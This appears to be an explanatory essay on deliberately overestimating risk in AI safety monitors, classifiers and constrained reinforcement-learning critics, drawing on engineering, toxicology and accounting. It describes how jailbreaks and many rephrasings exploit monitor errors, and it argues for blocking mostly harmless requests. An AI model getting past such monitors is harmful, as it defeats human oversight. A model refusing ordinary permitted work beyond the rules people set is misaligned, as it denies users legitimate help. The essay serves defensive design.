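# Overestimating risk on purpose to make AI systems safer

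## What it means to overestimate risk on purpose

Overestimating risk on purpose means estimating a danger as greater than the evidence supports, so that whoever acts on the estimate is more cautious. Structural engineers and toxicologists have worked this way for generations. In artificial intelligence (AI), the estimate might be the probability that a user's request is harmful, a prediction of how much damage a robot's next move will do, or a judgement of whether a new model could help someone build a weapon. Designers overestimate these risks because they expect missing a real danger to do far more harm than reacting to an imaginary one.

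Suppose a company runs a monitor, a program that estimates the chance that each user request to a language model is harmful. Someone asks how to scan a network for exposed servers, and the monitor estimates a 2% chance of harm. The company blocks requests at 10% or above, so this one would otherwise go through. But the designer has set the system to treat requests of this kind as if the chance were at least 10%, so the user gets a refusal.

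The 2% is the *best estimate*, the figure one would report without trying to err in either direction. It is *calibrated* if it matches the observed frequency, so that about one in fifty of the requests the monitor puts at 2% turns out to be harmful. The 10% is the *threshold*, the value at which the decision changes. *Bias* is error that leans consistently one way rather than scattering around the truth, so a deliberate overestimate is a bias. Suppose the monitor rightly puts a thousand requests at 2%, so about 20 are harmful and 980 are not. If the company blocks them all, it produces 980 *false positives*, harmless requests treated as harmful. If it lets them all through, it produces 20 *false negatives*, harmful requests treated as harmless. Blocking them all is therefore better only if one false negative is more than 49 times as bad as one false positive.

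Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), an announcement about one of the company's most capable language models, describes a real case. Anthropic deliberately sets the programs that screen cybersecurity requests to block some that it knows are probably harmless, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Blocked requests go to a less capable model, an arrangement Anthropic calls a *fallback*. Anthropic blocks a large fraction of requests even in a category it rates as low-risk, which includes network scanning. It does this because screening programs make errors that nobody can list in advance. They miss things, and users find odd phrasings, or jailbreaks, that slip past them. Many jailbreaks are narrow and get a user only slightly past the boundary. Because the boundary sits well short of the dangerous requests, the user most likely gains something harmless.

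A best estimate already takes bad outcomes into account, which is easy to forget when adding caution on top. The IFRS Foundation's accounting standard IAS 37 gives an example about warranties. A firm expects 75% of its products to have no defects, 20% to have minor ones and 5% to have major ones. Repairs would cost 1 million if every product had a minor defect and 4 million if every product had a major one. Any single product will most likely have no defects, but the firm's best estimate of its total repair bill is 0.20 × 1 million + 0.05 × 4 million = 400,000. A manager who books 600,000 instead of this accurate figure is overestimating on purpose.

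A monitor can also be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated on most kinds of request taken separately. Researchers often measure calibration by expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), take the gap in each bin between the predicted probability and the share of cases that turned out positive, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) reports an error of 0.336 for a program that decides when an assistant should offer help, before any adjustment of its probabilities. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tests a detector of AI misbehaviour and finds an error of 0.047 when it pools all its benchmarks, but a median error of 0.168 within a single benchmark, where even perfect calibration would have given 0.074. The detector ranked cases well, but its probabilities were off because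 the benchmarks differ in their *base rate*, the share of all cases that are harmful. A designer who means to inflate a calibrated 2% should therefore first check which population it was calibrated on, because the 2% may already be an overestimate in traffic where harm is rarer than in the test data.

When base rates are low, a small increase in a monitor's false positive rate also means many more false alarms. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of an email classifier that wrongly flags 1% of legitimate messages, or 500 a day for analysts to read. If the true rate is 1.5%, analysts have to read 750.

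### Three ways to add caution

The designer who wants the 2% request blocked could raise the estimate itself. If she multiplies every estimate by five, 2% becomes 10% and meets the threshold, and everyone who later reads the log sees 10% instead of 2%.

She could also report the upper end of a range rather than the middle. If the monitor has seen few requests about network scanning, the data might fit anything from 0.5% to 10%, and she would report 10%. That figure is an *upper confidence bound*, a value that the true quantity exceeds only with a small stated probability. Machine-learning researchers use the word *pessimism* for leaning towards the bad end when data are scarce. Toxicologists do something similar when they estimate the dose that produces a given level of response and then use the lower confidence limit on that dose. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors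 in chemical risk assessment* (2013), a review of the field's safety rules, notes that this gives scientists an incentive to run better studies, since good data narrow the range. A flat multiplier doesn't create this incentive, because it stays the same however good the data are.

Or she could keep her estimate at 2% and lower the threshold from 10% to 2%. The estimate stays calibrated, and the decision rule becomes more cautious.

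For a single yes-or-no decision, multiplying every estimate by five blocks the same requests as dividing the threshold by five. Using the upper bound of each estimate's range instead can rank requests in a different order. If one request has a best estimate of 2% and a range of 1% to 3%, and another has a best estimate of 1% and a range of 0 to 12%, a 10% threshold on the upper bound blocks only the second. No threshold on the best estimates can do that. Whether this is the right result is debatable. A calibrated 1% already averages over what the monitor does not know, so blocking the second request needs another justification, such as doubt that the estimate is calibrated for such unusual requests.

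### Corrections and margins

Some upward adjustments are not overestimates. Suppose the company checks its records and finds that 5% of the requests to which the monitor gave a 2% chance of being harmful turned out to be harmful. Raising those figures from 2% to 5% is a *correction* for a known tendency to underestimate, and 5% is the new best estimate. Raising them again to 10% creates a *safety margin*, a gap between the point at which the company acts and the point at which it expects harm. The correction makes the figures more accurate and is justified by evidence about past errors. Because the margin makes them less accurate, it has to be justified differently, either because one kind of mistake does more harm than the other or because there are dangers that nobody has managed to measure.

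Accountants have argued over how far caution should go. In 2014 the body that writes the international accounting standards was considering whether to restore the word "prudence" to its framework, and the IFRS Foundation's staff paper *Prudence* (2014) set out the options. The staff thought that managers may lean towards optimism, overstating what a firm owns and understating what it owes, and they accepted caution that brings the accounts back to neutral. They rejected a stronger proposal, that accounts should systematically overstate liabilities and understate assets, partly because excessive provisions in one year can hide poor results in a later one.

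In practice, correction can be hard to tell from deliberate overestimation, because the size of the existing underestimate is uncertain. An evaluator who suspects that a model could have done better on a test, and adds ten points to its score, may not know how much of the ten is correction. It still helps to ask how much is correction, because if two people who handle an estimate in turn each correct for the same optimism, the final estimate will be too high without anyone intending it. IAS 37 warns against this kind of duplication.

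### Engineering, toxicology and accounting

Engineers' use of numerical safety factors goes back to the nineteenth century. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, traces the term "safety factor" to a manual of applied mechanics that W. J. M. Rankine published in 1858. In the 1860s the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension. A bridge with a factor of 2 is calculated to carry twice the greatest load expected in use. (Engineers reserve "margin" for caution that is added rather than multiplied, such as a minimum distance between aircraft.) Safety factors cover heavier loads and worse materials than the designer foresaw, imperfect theories of how structures fail, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Statistics can describe the variation in loads and materials, though poorly at the extremes. The other three are mistakes in the calculation or its premises, and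 as Hansson observes, it is hard to see how a calculation could account for the possibility that it is wrong. That is probably the best general argument for extra caution, and it applies even to someone who trusts the best estimate within its limits.

The early factors were matters of judgement. NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a history from the US standards institute, describes codes that might hold stresses below 60% of the point at which the material yields, a factor of 5/3, although no one knew what risk of failure this implied. In 1980 four engineers published a replacement: separate factors for each kind of load, which they chose so as to reach a target probability of failure. Overshooting the target counted as a fault as well, because it makes buildings needlessly expensive. A standard rule for floors now requires strength for

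1.2 × D + 1.6 × L,

where D is the dead load (the weight of the structure) and L the live load (people, furniture). Live load gets the larger factor because it is more uncertain, as the reference site Steel Calculator's *Load Combinations* explains. With 100 tonnes of dead load and 50 of live load, the floor needs strength for 120 + 80 = 200 tonnes. The formula keeps the loads and the factors apart, so anyone can undo the inflation.

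Toxicologists set the acceptable daily dose of a chemical for people by dividing the highest dose that caused no observable harm in animals by 100. If that dose is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the limit for people is 0.5. Lehman and Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed the number, which was arbitrary. Later committees explained it as 10 × 10, with one factor of ten in case humans are more sensitive than the test animals and the other for differences among humans. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* argues that its originators meant it only to be adequate, though many people take it for a worst case. People can differ by much more than tenfold in how their bodies process a chemical, and in some studies the dose with no "observed" effect corresponds to effects as large as 25% that the experiment was too weak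 to detect. Part of the hundredfold factor therefore corrects for such problems, and the size of any remaining margin is unknown, so dividing by a large number does not guarantee that toxicologists overestimate the risk.

The 0.5 milligrams is also not a finding about where harm begins. In *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, Clausen and Cantwell (2007) conclude that such rules are methods for making decisions from incomplete data, and that people should not treat them as criteria of what is right.

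Financial accounting now puts much of its caution in the thresholds for recording uncertain gains and obligations, rather than in the estimates themselves. Under the accounting standard IAS 37, a firm must use its best estimate of a liability and may not treat a bad outcome as more probable than it realistically is. But it records an uncertain obligation once it is more likely than not that it will have to pay, and an uncertain gain only when the gain is virtually certain.

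### Where the choice arises in an AI system

Designers of AI systems meet the same choice in training, in capability testing and in monitoring.

Training produces a *policy*, the rule a system uses to choose what to do, such as which way a robot steers or which word a language model writes next. The policy is usually a neural network. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well it did, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to collect more reward. Because an action's consequences may come much later, many methods also train a *critic*, a second network that predicts the total future reward. A *cost critic* predicts future harm or rule violations instead. For language models, the reward often comes from a *reward model*, a network that scores answers and is typically trained on people's judgements of which of two answers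 is better. A designer can make the cost critic overestimate harm, or make the reward model give lower scores to answers it has little basis for judging. Some methods also cap the total predicted harm, and lowering the cap works like lowering a threshold. These changes affect what the system learns to do through many small training updates, long before anyone decides whether to block a particular action.

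Capability testing checks whether a finished model could do dangerous things if someone wanted it to. Testers use prompts, tools or further training to bring out as much of the model's ability as they can, which is called *elicitation*, but a test shows only what they managed to bring out. Since a model may fail only because it needed a better prompt, developers can add to the measured score or act at a score below the level that worries them. They then use the results to decide on later safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in the company's assessments, the model could significantly help someone trying to develop a biological weapon. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

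Monitoring relies on *classifiers*, models that sort inputs into classes, commonly by giving each input a score and comparing it with a threshold. Anthropic's classifiers screen requests and answers during a conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a further layer in which the language model Claude rates each conversation just after replying. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations, these ratings caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. A designer who tolerates more false alarms can catch more of the rest. Anthropic has moved its own boundaries in both directions. It gave Fable 5 a much wider safety margin in cybersecurity than any earlier model, and in August 2026 it retrained the biology classifier to let more harmless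 questions through, which cut biology fallbacks in its tests by about 85%.

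## Deciding whether to inflate the estimate or lower the threshold

How cautious a monitor should be depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the best estimate of the probability that a request is harmful, L_FP the loss from a false positive and L_FN the loss from a false negative. If the company blocks the request, there is a 1 − p chance that it has refused something harmless, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × L_FP. If it lets the request through, its expected loss is p × L_FN. Blocking has the lower expected loss when

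(1 − p) × L_FP < p × L_FN,

which is the same as

p > L_FP / (L_FP + L_FN).

If a false negative is 99 times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. The company should then block a request that is 98% likely to be harmless, so calibrated estimates can lead to very cautious behaviour.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the rule for classifiers and illustrates it with a bank deciding whether to refuse a credit card payment. The bank earns 2% of a legitimate payment and loses the whole amount of a fraudulent one. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 in annoyance. For a $100 payment, wrongly refusing therefore costs $22 and wrongly approving costs $120, so the bank should refuse when the chance of fraud exceeds 22/142, about 15%. For a $10,000 payment, the costs are $220 and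 $10,020, and the threshold falls to about 2%. If each payment has a 5% chance of fraud, the bank should refuse the $10,000 payment but approve the $100 one. In the same way, an AI company can use a lower threshold for requests about pathogens than for requests about network scanning, while estimating both probabilities honestly.

Biologists use similar reasoning to explain why bodies raise so many false alarms. In *The smoke detector principle* (2018), Nesse considers an animal that hears what might be a lion. The animal loses 100 calories by fleeing and 10,000 if a lion attacks, so it should flee whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. This is the same threshold as before, because failing to flee from a real lion loses the animal a net 9,900 calories, 99 times as much as a false alarm. When the animal flees from noises right at the threshold, 99% of its flights are false alarms. Nesse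 applies that figure to all its flights, but the animal also flees from louder and clearer noises, which are more often lions.

Nesse's calculation assumes that fleeing gives complete protection. In *What's Your Law?* (2004) he gives a more general rule that compares the loss from using a defence with the harm it would prevent. If fleeing prevented only half the expected damage, the animal should flee only when the chance of danger reaches 2%. A company whose users can easily find the blocked information elsewhere should likewise set a higher threshold than it would if blocking prevented all the harm.

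The threshold falls fastest when the costs first become unequal. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, show this with a model in which z is the cost of the worse error divided by the cost of the milder one. Someone who minimizes expected cost acts once the probability reaches 1 / (1 + z), which is 50% when the costs are equal, 10% when z is 9 and 1% when z is 99. Raising z from 9 to 99 lowers the threshold by only nine percentage points, but this can still matter a great deal for a monitor, since most of its traffic may fall between 1% and 10%.

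### When inflation changes nothing, and when it does damage

Multiplying every estimate by 50 and blocking at 50% gives the same decisions as keeping the original estimates and blocking at 1%, so the exaggeration adds nothing for this one decision.

Inflating the estimate misleads anyone who uses the figures for another purpose. Suppose the log contains 1,000 requests that either approach would allow, each with a best estimate of a 0.2% chance of being harmful. A manager using those estimates to decide how many investigators to hire would expect 2 harmful requests. If the log showed an inflated figure of 10% for each, the manager would expect 100.

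Multiplying also loses information. A request at 3% would become 150%, which is not a probability, so the designer has to cap the figures at 100%. Every request from 2% upwards is then recorded as 100%. If the company later wants people to review requests between 1% and 20% and to block only those above 20%, it can't tell from the inflated log which requests were above 20%.

A designer can also inflate estimates less visibly, by changing the training data. Many classifiers predict "harmful" when their estimate passes 50%. Elkan proves that multiplying the number of harmless training examples by p* / (1 − p*) makes such a classifier act at a true probability of p* instead. For a 1% threshold this is 1/99, so the designer keeps one harmless example in every 99. Harmful requests are then much more common in the training data than in real traffic, so the classifier estimates 50% for a request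 whose real probability of being harmful is 1%.

Elkan found that rebalancing the training data had little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce. For these methods, he recommends training on the data as they are and accounting for the costs of errors in the decision. *Cost-Sensitive Learning*, a textbook chapter, agrees that moving the threshold is optimal when the probabilities are correct, and notes that one model can then serve several sets of costs. But it adds that if harmful examples are very rare, a model may learn almost nothing about them. No threshold can then separate cases to which the model assigns the same probability, so the costs have to be included in training.

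Even then the designer doesn't have to report inflated figures. Elkan gives a formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another. In the example above, the formula divides the odds by 99. An output of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which become 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. The conversion is exact only if the classifier's probabilities were right for its training data and if real traffic differs from that data only in the proportion of harmful requests.

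A score often ranks requests well without being an accurate probability. The expected-cost formula can then give the wrong threshold, and the remedy is to try several thresholds on fresh data and choose the one with the lowest total cost of mistakes. *Empirical Thresholding*, a set of lecture slides, does this for loan applications with XGBoost, a popular learning method, and finds that the lowest-cost threshold is far from the theoretical 75%. scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, includes a tool that automates this search.

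### The case for neutral estimates

Some people argue that an estimate of how likely a request is to be harmful should depend only on facts, and that any caution should go into the rule for deciding whether to refuse it. That rule depends on values, because the company has to decide how many harmless requests it should refuse in order to stop one harmful request.

The argument has come up in evolutionary psychology. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, propose that where one kind of error was more harmful throughout our evolutionary history, natural selection should have favoured a bias towards the less harmful one. McKay and Efferson agree that selection should have made people behave cautiously, but they deny that this requires mistaken beliefs. One of their examples is judging from sound when an approaching object will arrive. Expecting it too early is safer than expecting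 it too late, but it is better still to estimate its arrival correctly and move out of the way in good time.

In *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020) tested the idea with a model and an experiment. When one kind of error had worse consequences than the other, people made it less often and made the other more often. A prompt meant to trigger a known bias in people's beliefs had no detectable effect on their choices. In the model, people who misread evidence in the cautious direction usually still moved towards the truth, but their bias could stop them from reaching it. A company that trains its next monitor on a log of inflated estimates could run into the same problem.

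Neutral estimates are also easier to check. If the monitor assigns a 10% risk to each of a thousand requests and only two are harmful, a company that expects calibrated estimates knows that something is wrong. If the company inflates its estimates, it first has to work out how many harmful requests it should have expected. And if a company states that it treats a missed harmful request as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, users, managers or regulators can dispute that ratio, whereas they could easily overlook a multiplier inside the software.

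One objection to the expected-cost approach is that nobody knows the costs. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) applies the approach to AI regulation and concludes that it is difficult to use for general-purpose models, because they have so many uses that no one can credibly say what a regulator's mistakes would cost. This limits the formula, but inflating the estimate doesn't avoid the problem. Anyone who multiplies the estimate by 50 and acts at 50% has chosen a cost ratio of 99 to 1, even if unintentionally.

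I think it is better to keep the estimate neutral and lower the threshold for a single decision whose threshold the designer controls. McKay and Efferson allow an exception where something prevents people from forming accurate beliefs. If an estimate of the arrival time will be wrong anyway, it is better for it to be too early than too late. For AI systems, this exception matters most when nobody can calibrate the estimate and its users will act on it without adjusting it.

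### When the forecast is the decision

A well-known result in economics seems to support biased estimates. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) shows that if guessing too low is worse than guessing too high, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is generally above the average outcome.

Suppose a company is deciding how many hours of human review to book for tomorrow. It expects to need 100, and its forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical error) of 20. If each hour it falls short costs a and each hour it books but doesn't need costs b, the best number to book is the one that demand stays below with probability a / (a + b). If a is 9 times b, that probability is 90%, and the best number is 100 + 1.28 × 20, or about 126 hours.

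The extra 26 hours are right only for that amount of uncertainty. On a quiet day, when the standard deviation is 2 hours, the company should add about 3 hours. If it adds 26, its expected loss is about 26 units (one unit is the cost of an unneeded hour), compared with about 8 if it adds nothing. Christoffersen and Diebold find more generally that a constant bias can do worse than no bias when uncertainty is low.

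But booking 126 hours is a decision. The company still expects to need 100, and someone estimating next month's wages should use 100. If the company records the expected demand and its standard deviation, each user can choose a figure that suits their own costs. A biased forecast makes sense when people will act directly on a single number and they all face the same costs.

### Choosing the option that looks safest

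Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model and wants to release the least dangerous. All ten are equally dangerous, but each test result has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. The version with the lowest result will probably be one whose error made it look safer. On average, it looks 1.54 points safer than it is.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It grows with the number of options, but at a slowing rate, from 0.56 standard deviations for two options to 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a figure of about 2 for thirty.

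*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the proof for choosing the highest value. For risks, let k be the version with the lowest estimated risk and m the version with the lowest true risk. The estimate for k is no higher than the estimate for m, and the true risk of k is no lower than that of m, so the estimate minus the true risk is no greater for k than for m. This difference averages zero for m, because the tests are unbiased and m does not depend on the test results. It therefore averages zero or less for k.

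The effect is largest when all ten versions are equally dangerous. If their actual risks differ, the developer picks the safest one more often and the effect shrinks. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting an error in their original simulation, give figures for three options. When each option is one standard deviation better than the next, the effect is 0.54 and the chance of choosing correctly is 73%. When the gap is three standard deviations, the effect is only 0.07. The effect also shrinks when the same mistake affects every test, because the mistake doesn't favour one version over another.

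If the developer adds 1.54 points to all ten results, the same version still comes out lowest. The addition matters only if there is a fixed limit. Suppose the true risk of every version is 6 points and the developer will release nothing above 5. The lowest-scoring version scores 4.46 on average and usually passes. Adding 1.54 corrects its average score to the true value of 6.

To improve the choice itself, the developer has to treat uncertain results differently from reliable ones. Smith and Winkler recommend combining each result with what one knew beforehand. With normal distributions this gives

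adjusted estimate = w × test result + (1 − w) × average risk, where w = 1 / (1 + σ²/τ²).

Let σ be the standard deviation of the test's error and τ the standard deviation of the true risks. Suppose similar models have an average risk of 10 points and τ is 2. Version A scores 7 on a good test, with σ = 1. Version B scores 5 on a poor test, with σ = 4. For A, the weight w is 0.8 and the adjusted estimate is 7.6. For B, the weight is 0.2 and the adjusted estimate is 9. A is the better choice because its adjusted estimate is lower, even though B had the lower score. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves that choosing this way gives outcomes at least as good on average, provided the assumptions about the average and the spread are right.

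The adjusted figures are best estimates, and they can be lower than the raw scores. For example, a version that scores 15 on the poor test gets an adjusted estimate of 11. A pessimistic designer would instead deliberately overestimate the risks by adding a penalty to each score. A penalty of one standard deviation gives 8 for A, 9 for B and 19 for the third version, so this also selects A. This method doesn't require knowing the average risk or the spread. Ben-Haim asks where people are supposed to get such information, and for a new kind of AI system there may be no good answer. The size of the penalty is also a matter of judgement, but a penalty that grows with uncertainty at least counts against the options that are most likely to look safest by luck.

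If testing takes few resources, the developer can avoid the problem by testing the chosen version again and reporting only the new result. Errors in the new test didn't affect which version was chosen, so they don't bias the result in either direction.

### When someone else controls the threshold

A company may sell its monitor to customers whose software always blocks at an estimated risk of 50%. If the company thinks the software should block at 1% but can't persuade customers to change it, multiplying the estimates by 50 gets the same result. Scientists conventionally use a fixed threshold too, accepting a finding only if it passes a 5% significance test, however much harm a missed danger would do. *The Precautionary Principle as a Heuristic Patch* (Kaivanto and Kwon, 2015) interprets the precautionary principle, which allows regulators to act before the science is settled, as a patch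 for this threshold.

Inflating the estimate works only while the threshold stays the same. If a customer who doesn't know about the multiplier later lowers the threshold from 50% to 10% to be careful, the software will block requests that have only a 0.2% chance of being harmful. Among requests at that probability, it refuses 499 harmless ones for each harmful one. The company should therefore supply the best estimate alongside the inflated one and tell customers which threshold the inflated one is for.

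### When the estimator wants a low figure

A developer that estimates the danger of its own product has a reason to want a low answer. If its past estimates turned out to be half the true risk, doubling the next one corrects for that error. Without such a record, the choice of multiplier is a guess, and the developer may lower its estimate in anticipation.

Suppose a regulator triples every developer's risk estimate and refuses approval if the result is above 1%. Two developers each have a product with a true risk of 0.6%. One reports 0.6%, which becomes 1.8%, and the regulator refuses approval. The other dishonestly reports 0.2%, which becomes 0.6%, and the regulator approves the product. Tripling the estimates therefore puts honest developers at a disadvantage. An independent estimate would more directly address the conflict of interest developers have in assessing their own products.

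The regulator can also put the burden of proof on the developer. Kaivanto distinguishes versions of the precautionary principle by where they place this burden, if they place it at all. The Rio Declaration of 1992, which he classes as weak, doesn't mention it, while the Wingspread Statement of 1998 puts it on whoever proposes the activity. A still stronger version would forbid a risky activity until scientists show that it will not cause the damage, which, taken literally, requires certainty. A more workable rule is to judge the developer by the upper confidence bound on the risk, which gives the developer a reason to run better tests.

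### When someone is searching for the errors

*Security mindset fire alarms and trigger signatures* points out that an alarm needs a different design if an intelligent adversary is trying to defeat it, and that aeroplane toilets are one of the few places where smoke detectors have this problem. Elsewhere they mostly detect accidental fires, whereas monitors for language models have to deal with adversaries all the time.

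An attacker who tries many phrasings is looking for one that the monitor underestimates. This is the optimizer's curse with very many options. If the monitor's errors were independent and followed a normal distribution, the most favourable of a thousand attempts would look about 3.2 standard deviations too safe. A margin of two standard deviations would be only about enough for thirty attempts. Real attackers can do better, because they learn from each refusal and don't have to try phrasings at random.

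Good calibration on ordinary traffic gives little protection against attackers, because they deliberately send requests unlike that traffic. Multiplying every estimate by the same number helps only as much as lowering the threshold would. If a dangerous request gets an estimate of 0.1%, multiplying by 50 raises it to 5%, still far below a 50% threshold. Raising estimates only for unfamiliar requests can help more, because the monitor is most likely to be wrong about those. Some dangerous requests will still look familiar and get low estimates, so the designer has to find them and retrain the monitor.

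Training can exploit errors even without an attacker. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes how this happens in Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning. To update its value estimates, the system repeatedly picks the action with the highest estimated value and treats that estimate as correct. Even if every estimate starts out unbiased, the updated ones will be too high. Conversely, a cost critic can underestimate harm when training favours the actions it predicts to be safest. In Q-learning, using one set of estimates to choose the action and another to value it reduces the bias without deliberate pessimism.

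### A checklist for the choice

- Estimate what a false positive and a false negative would cost, counting only the harm that acting would prevent, and calculate the threshold. Do this separately for categories with different stakes.
- Check the estimates against outcomes in the population where people will use them, and correct any known underestimate before adding a margin.
- If you control the threshold, lower it and leave the estimate alone. If the scores are not reliable probabilities, compare several thresholds on fresh data.
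- When choosing among options with unequal evidence, adjust for the uncertainty of each one. Retest the winner if you can.
- If the threshold is fixed, inflate a copy of the estimate. Record the original, the multiplier and the threshold it was meant for, and stop inflating if that threshold changes.
- Where someone benefits from a low figure, get an independent estimate. Where someone is searching for errors, test with people who are trying to find them, and raise the estimates most where the data are thin.

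## Training an agent with a critic that overestimates danger

Suppose a four-legged robot learns to walk by trial and error. It collects reward for speed, and a fall may break it. Its designers want it to walk as fast as it can while falling in at most 3% of its attempts, and they want this to hold while it is still learning. Each attempt is an *episode*, and the task is to

maximize expected reward, subject to: expected failures per episode ≤ χ.

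The limit χ (chi) is 0.03 here. When harm is a matter of degree, designers instead limit the expected total harm in an episode, for example by counting one unit for every moment the robot spends in a danger zone.

The robot depends on a cost critic, which predicts how much future cost will follow from a given action in a given situation, or *state*. The designers could train an accurate critic and lower χ, much as a company can keep a monitor's estimates calibrated and lower its threshold. But the critic is still learning while the robot uses it, and it learns from data that the robot's choices produce, so its errors affect which data it gets next.

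### Why ordinary cost critics underestimate

A critic usually learns by moving each prediction towards a target, which consists of the cost the agent has just incurred plus the critic's own prediction for the next step:

target = cost now + γ × predicted cost from the next step on.

The *discount factor* γ is slightly below 1 and gives later costs less weight. When an agent is over its limit, training pushes it towards the action with the lowest predicted cost, so the target includes the predicted cost of whichever next action looks safest. That prediction is too low on average because of the optimizer's curse. The critic then learns to underestimate the cost at the previous step, and the error spreads backwards through the episode.

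Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, tested whether critics underestimate cost in practice. They trained agents with two standard methods. Constrained policy optimization makes small updates to the policy and keeps the predicted cost within a set limit. The PID Lagrangian method subtracts a penalty for cost from the reward and adjusts that penalty according to how the cost compares with the limit. During training, they ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes, averaged the costs it incurred, and compared them with the critic's predictions. The predictions were consistently too low under both methods.

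One argument for using a critic that overestimates danger is that underestimating it does more damage. If the critic underestimates the cost of a high-reward action, the action looks like a safe way to earn more reward, so the agent keeps choosing it. If the critic overestimates the cost, the agent avoids the action, which limits how far the error spreads. But the agent may then never collect the data that would correct the critic, whereas it learns the cost of an underestimated action by trying it.

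### Adding a cost for remembered dangers

Gao and colleagues' own method, MICE, keeps a memory of states in which the agent recently incurred a cost. When the agent enters a new state, the method finds the ten most similar states in memory and scores each by

similarity = 0.001 / (distance² + 0.001).

An identical state scores 1, and a state 0.1 away scores about 0.09. The method sums the scores, takes the square root, and rescales the result to get a penalty for being near remembered danger. It then multiplies this penalty by a weight β and adds it to the critic's target.

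MICE then compares the critic's predictions with the costs in recent episodes, raising β if the predictions are too low and lowering it if they are too high. A further factor shrinks β towards zero as training goes on, so in theory the critic's predictions end up at the true cost. MICE therefore mostly corrects underestimates, though it may overestimate the cost of dangerous states for a while.

Gao and colleagues tested MICE on eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, running the training six times with different random numbers. In four of the tasks a small robot or car had to navigate around hazards or stay within boundaries, and in the other four a simulated body had to run without exceeding a speed limit. MICE broke the cost limit much less than earlier methods did and earned similar or higher rewards. In the running tasks it stayed within the cost limit throughout training. The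 critic's average error came close to zero.

Gao and colleagues also replaced the remembered-danger cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. All three constants reduced the reward, and the agent broke the limit more often with 5 than with 3. So adding more predicted cost doesn't reliably make an agent safer, and it matters a lot where the designer adds it. Training two critics and using the higher prediction reduced the underestimation but didn't remove it. They attribute this to the two networks making related errors.

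The memory can't help with dangers the agent has never encountered. Where encountering them would be too harmful, as in driving, the paper suggests filling the memory from existing records.

### Building the overestimate into the critic's training

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, went further and trained the critic to overestimate on purpose. Their critic predicts the probability of a catastrophic failure, such as a fall, and the only safety information it gets is whether a failure has occurred. It learns by minimizing

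α × (average prediction for recorded actions − average prediction for the policy's actions) + ½ × average of (prediction − target)².

The squared term trains the critic in the ordinary way, and it is the only term left when α = 0. The term with α pushes the critic's predictions up for actions that the current policy would choose and down for actions in the record of past experience.

The effect is easiest to see in a critic that stores a separate number for every state and action. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

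prediction = target + α × (p_policy / p_record − 1),

where p_policy is how often the current policy chooses the action in that state and p_record is its share of the recorded actions there. Suppose a robot can take a long way round, with a target of 2%, or a short cut, with a target of 4%. The record contains the long way 80% of the time and the short cut 20%, but the policy now chooses each half the time. With α = 0.02, the prediction for the short cut rises to 7% and the prediction for the long way falls to 1.25%. Averaged over the policy's choices, the predicted risk goes up from 3% to about 4.1%.

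The critic therefore overestimates the policy's risk on average, though it may underestimate the risk of a particular action. It raises its estimates most for actions that the policy has begun to choose more often but that rarely appear in the record. This is sensible because the critic has the least data on those actions. But a neural network can't adjust each prediction separately, so changing the estimate for one action also changes the estimates for similar ones.

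The agent uses the critic in two ways. Before each step it draws an action from its policy and checks the predicted risk against a threshold:

threshold = (1 − γ) × (χ − failure rate in the previous round).

With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and a recent failure rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.02%. With a recent failure rate of 5%, the threshold is negative, so no action can pass. In practice, the agent draws up to 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted risk, even if none passes. The lowest of 100 noisy predictions is likely to be an underestimate, which is another reason to train the critic to overestimate risk.

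The critic also affects how the policy changes. Each update increases the reward minus λ times the predicted risk, and training adjusts λ to keep predicted failures within the limit χ. Another rule keeps the new policy close to the old one, because the critic has learned mainly from what the old policy did.

### What the failure bound guarantees

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the new policy's chance of failure after each update is at most

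χ + ζ − Δ / (1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)².

Here ζ is the error from measuring the failure rate on a limited sample, and Δ is the critic's average overestimate. The last term accounts for the change in the policy, where δ limits how far the policy may move in one update and ε measures how much the new policy's actions change the risk in the worst state.

Because the overestimate enters with a minus sign, a larger Δ lowers the bound. Lowering the limit χ by Δ / (1 − γ) would have the same effect. With γ = 0.99, for example, an average overestimate of 0.0001 lowers the bound as much as reducing χ by 0.01. The case for overestimating therefore has to rest on the critic raising its risk estimates more for some actions than for others, which a lower limit doesn't do.

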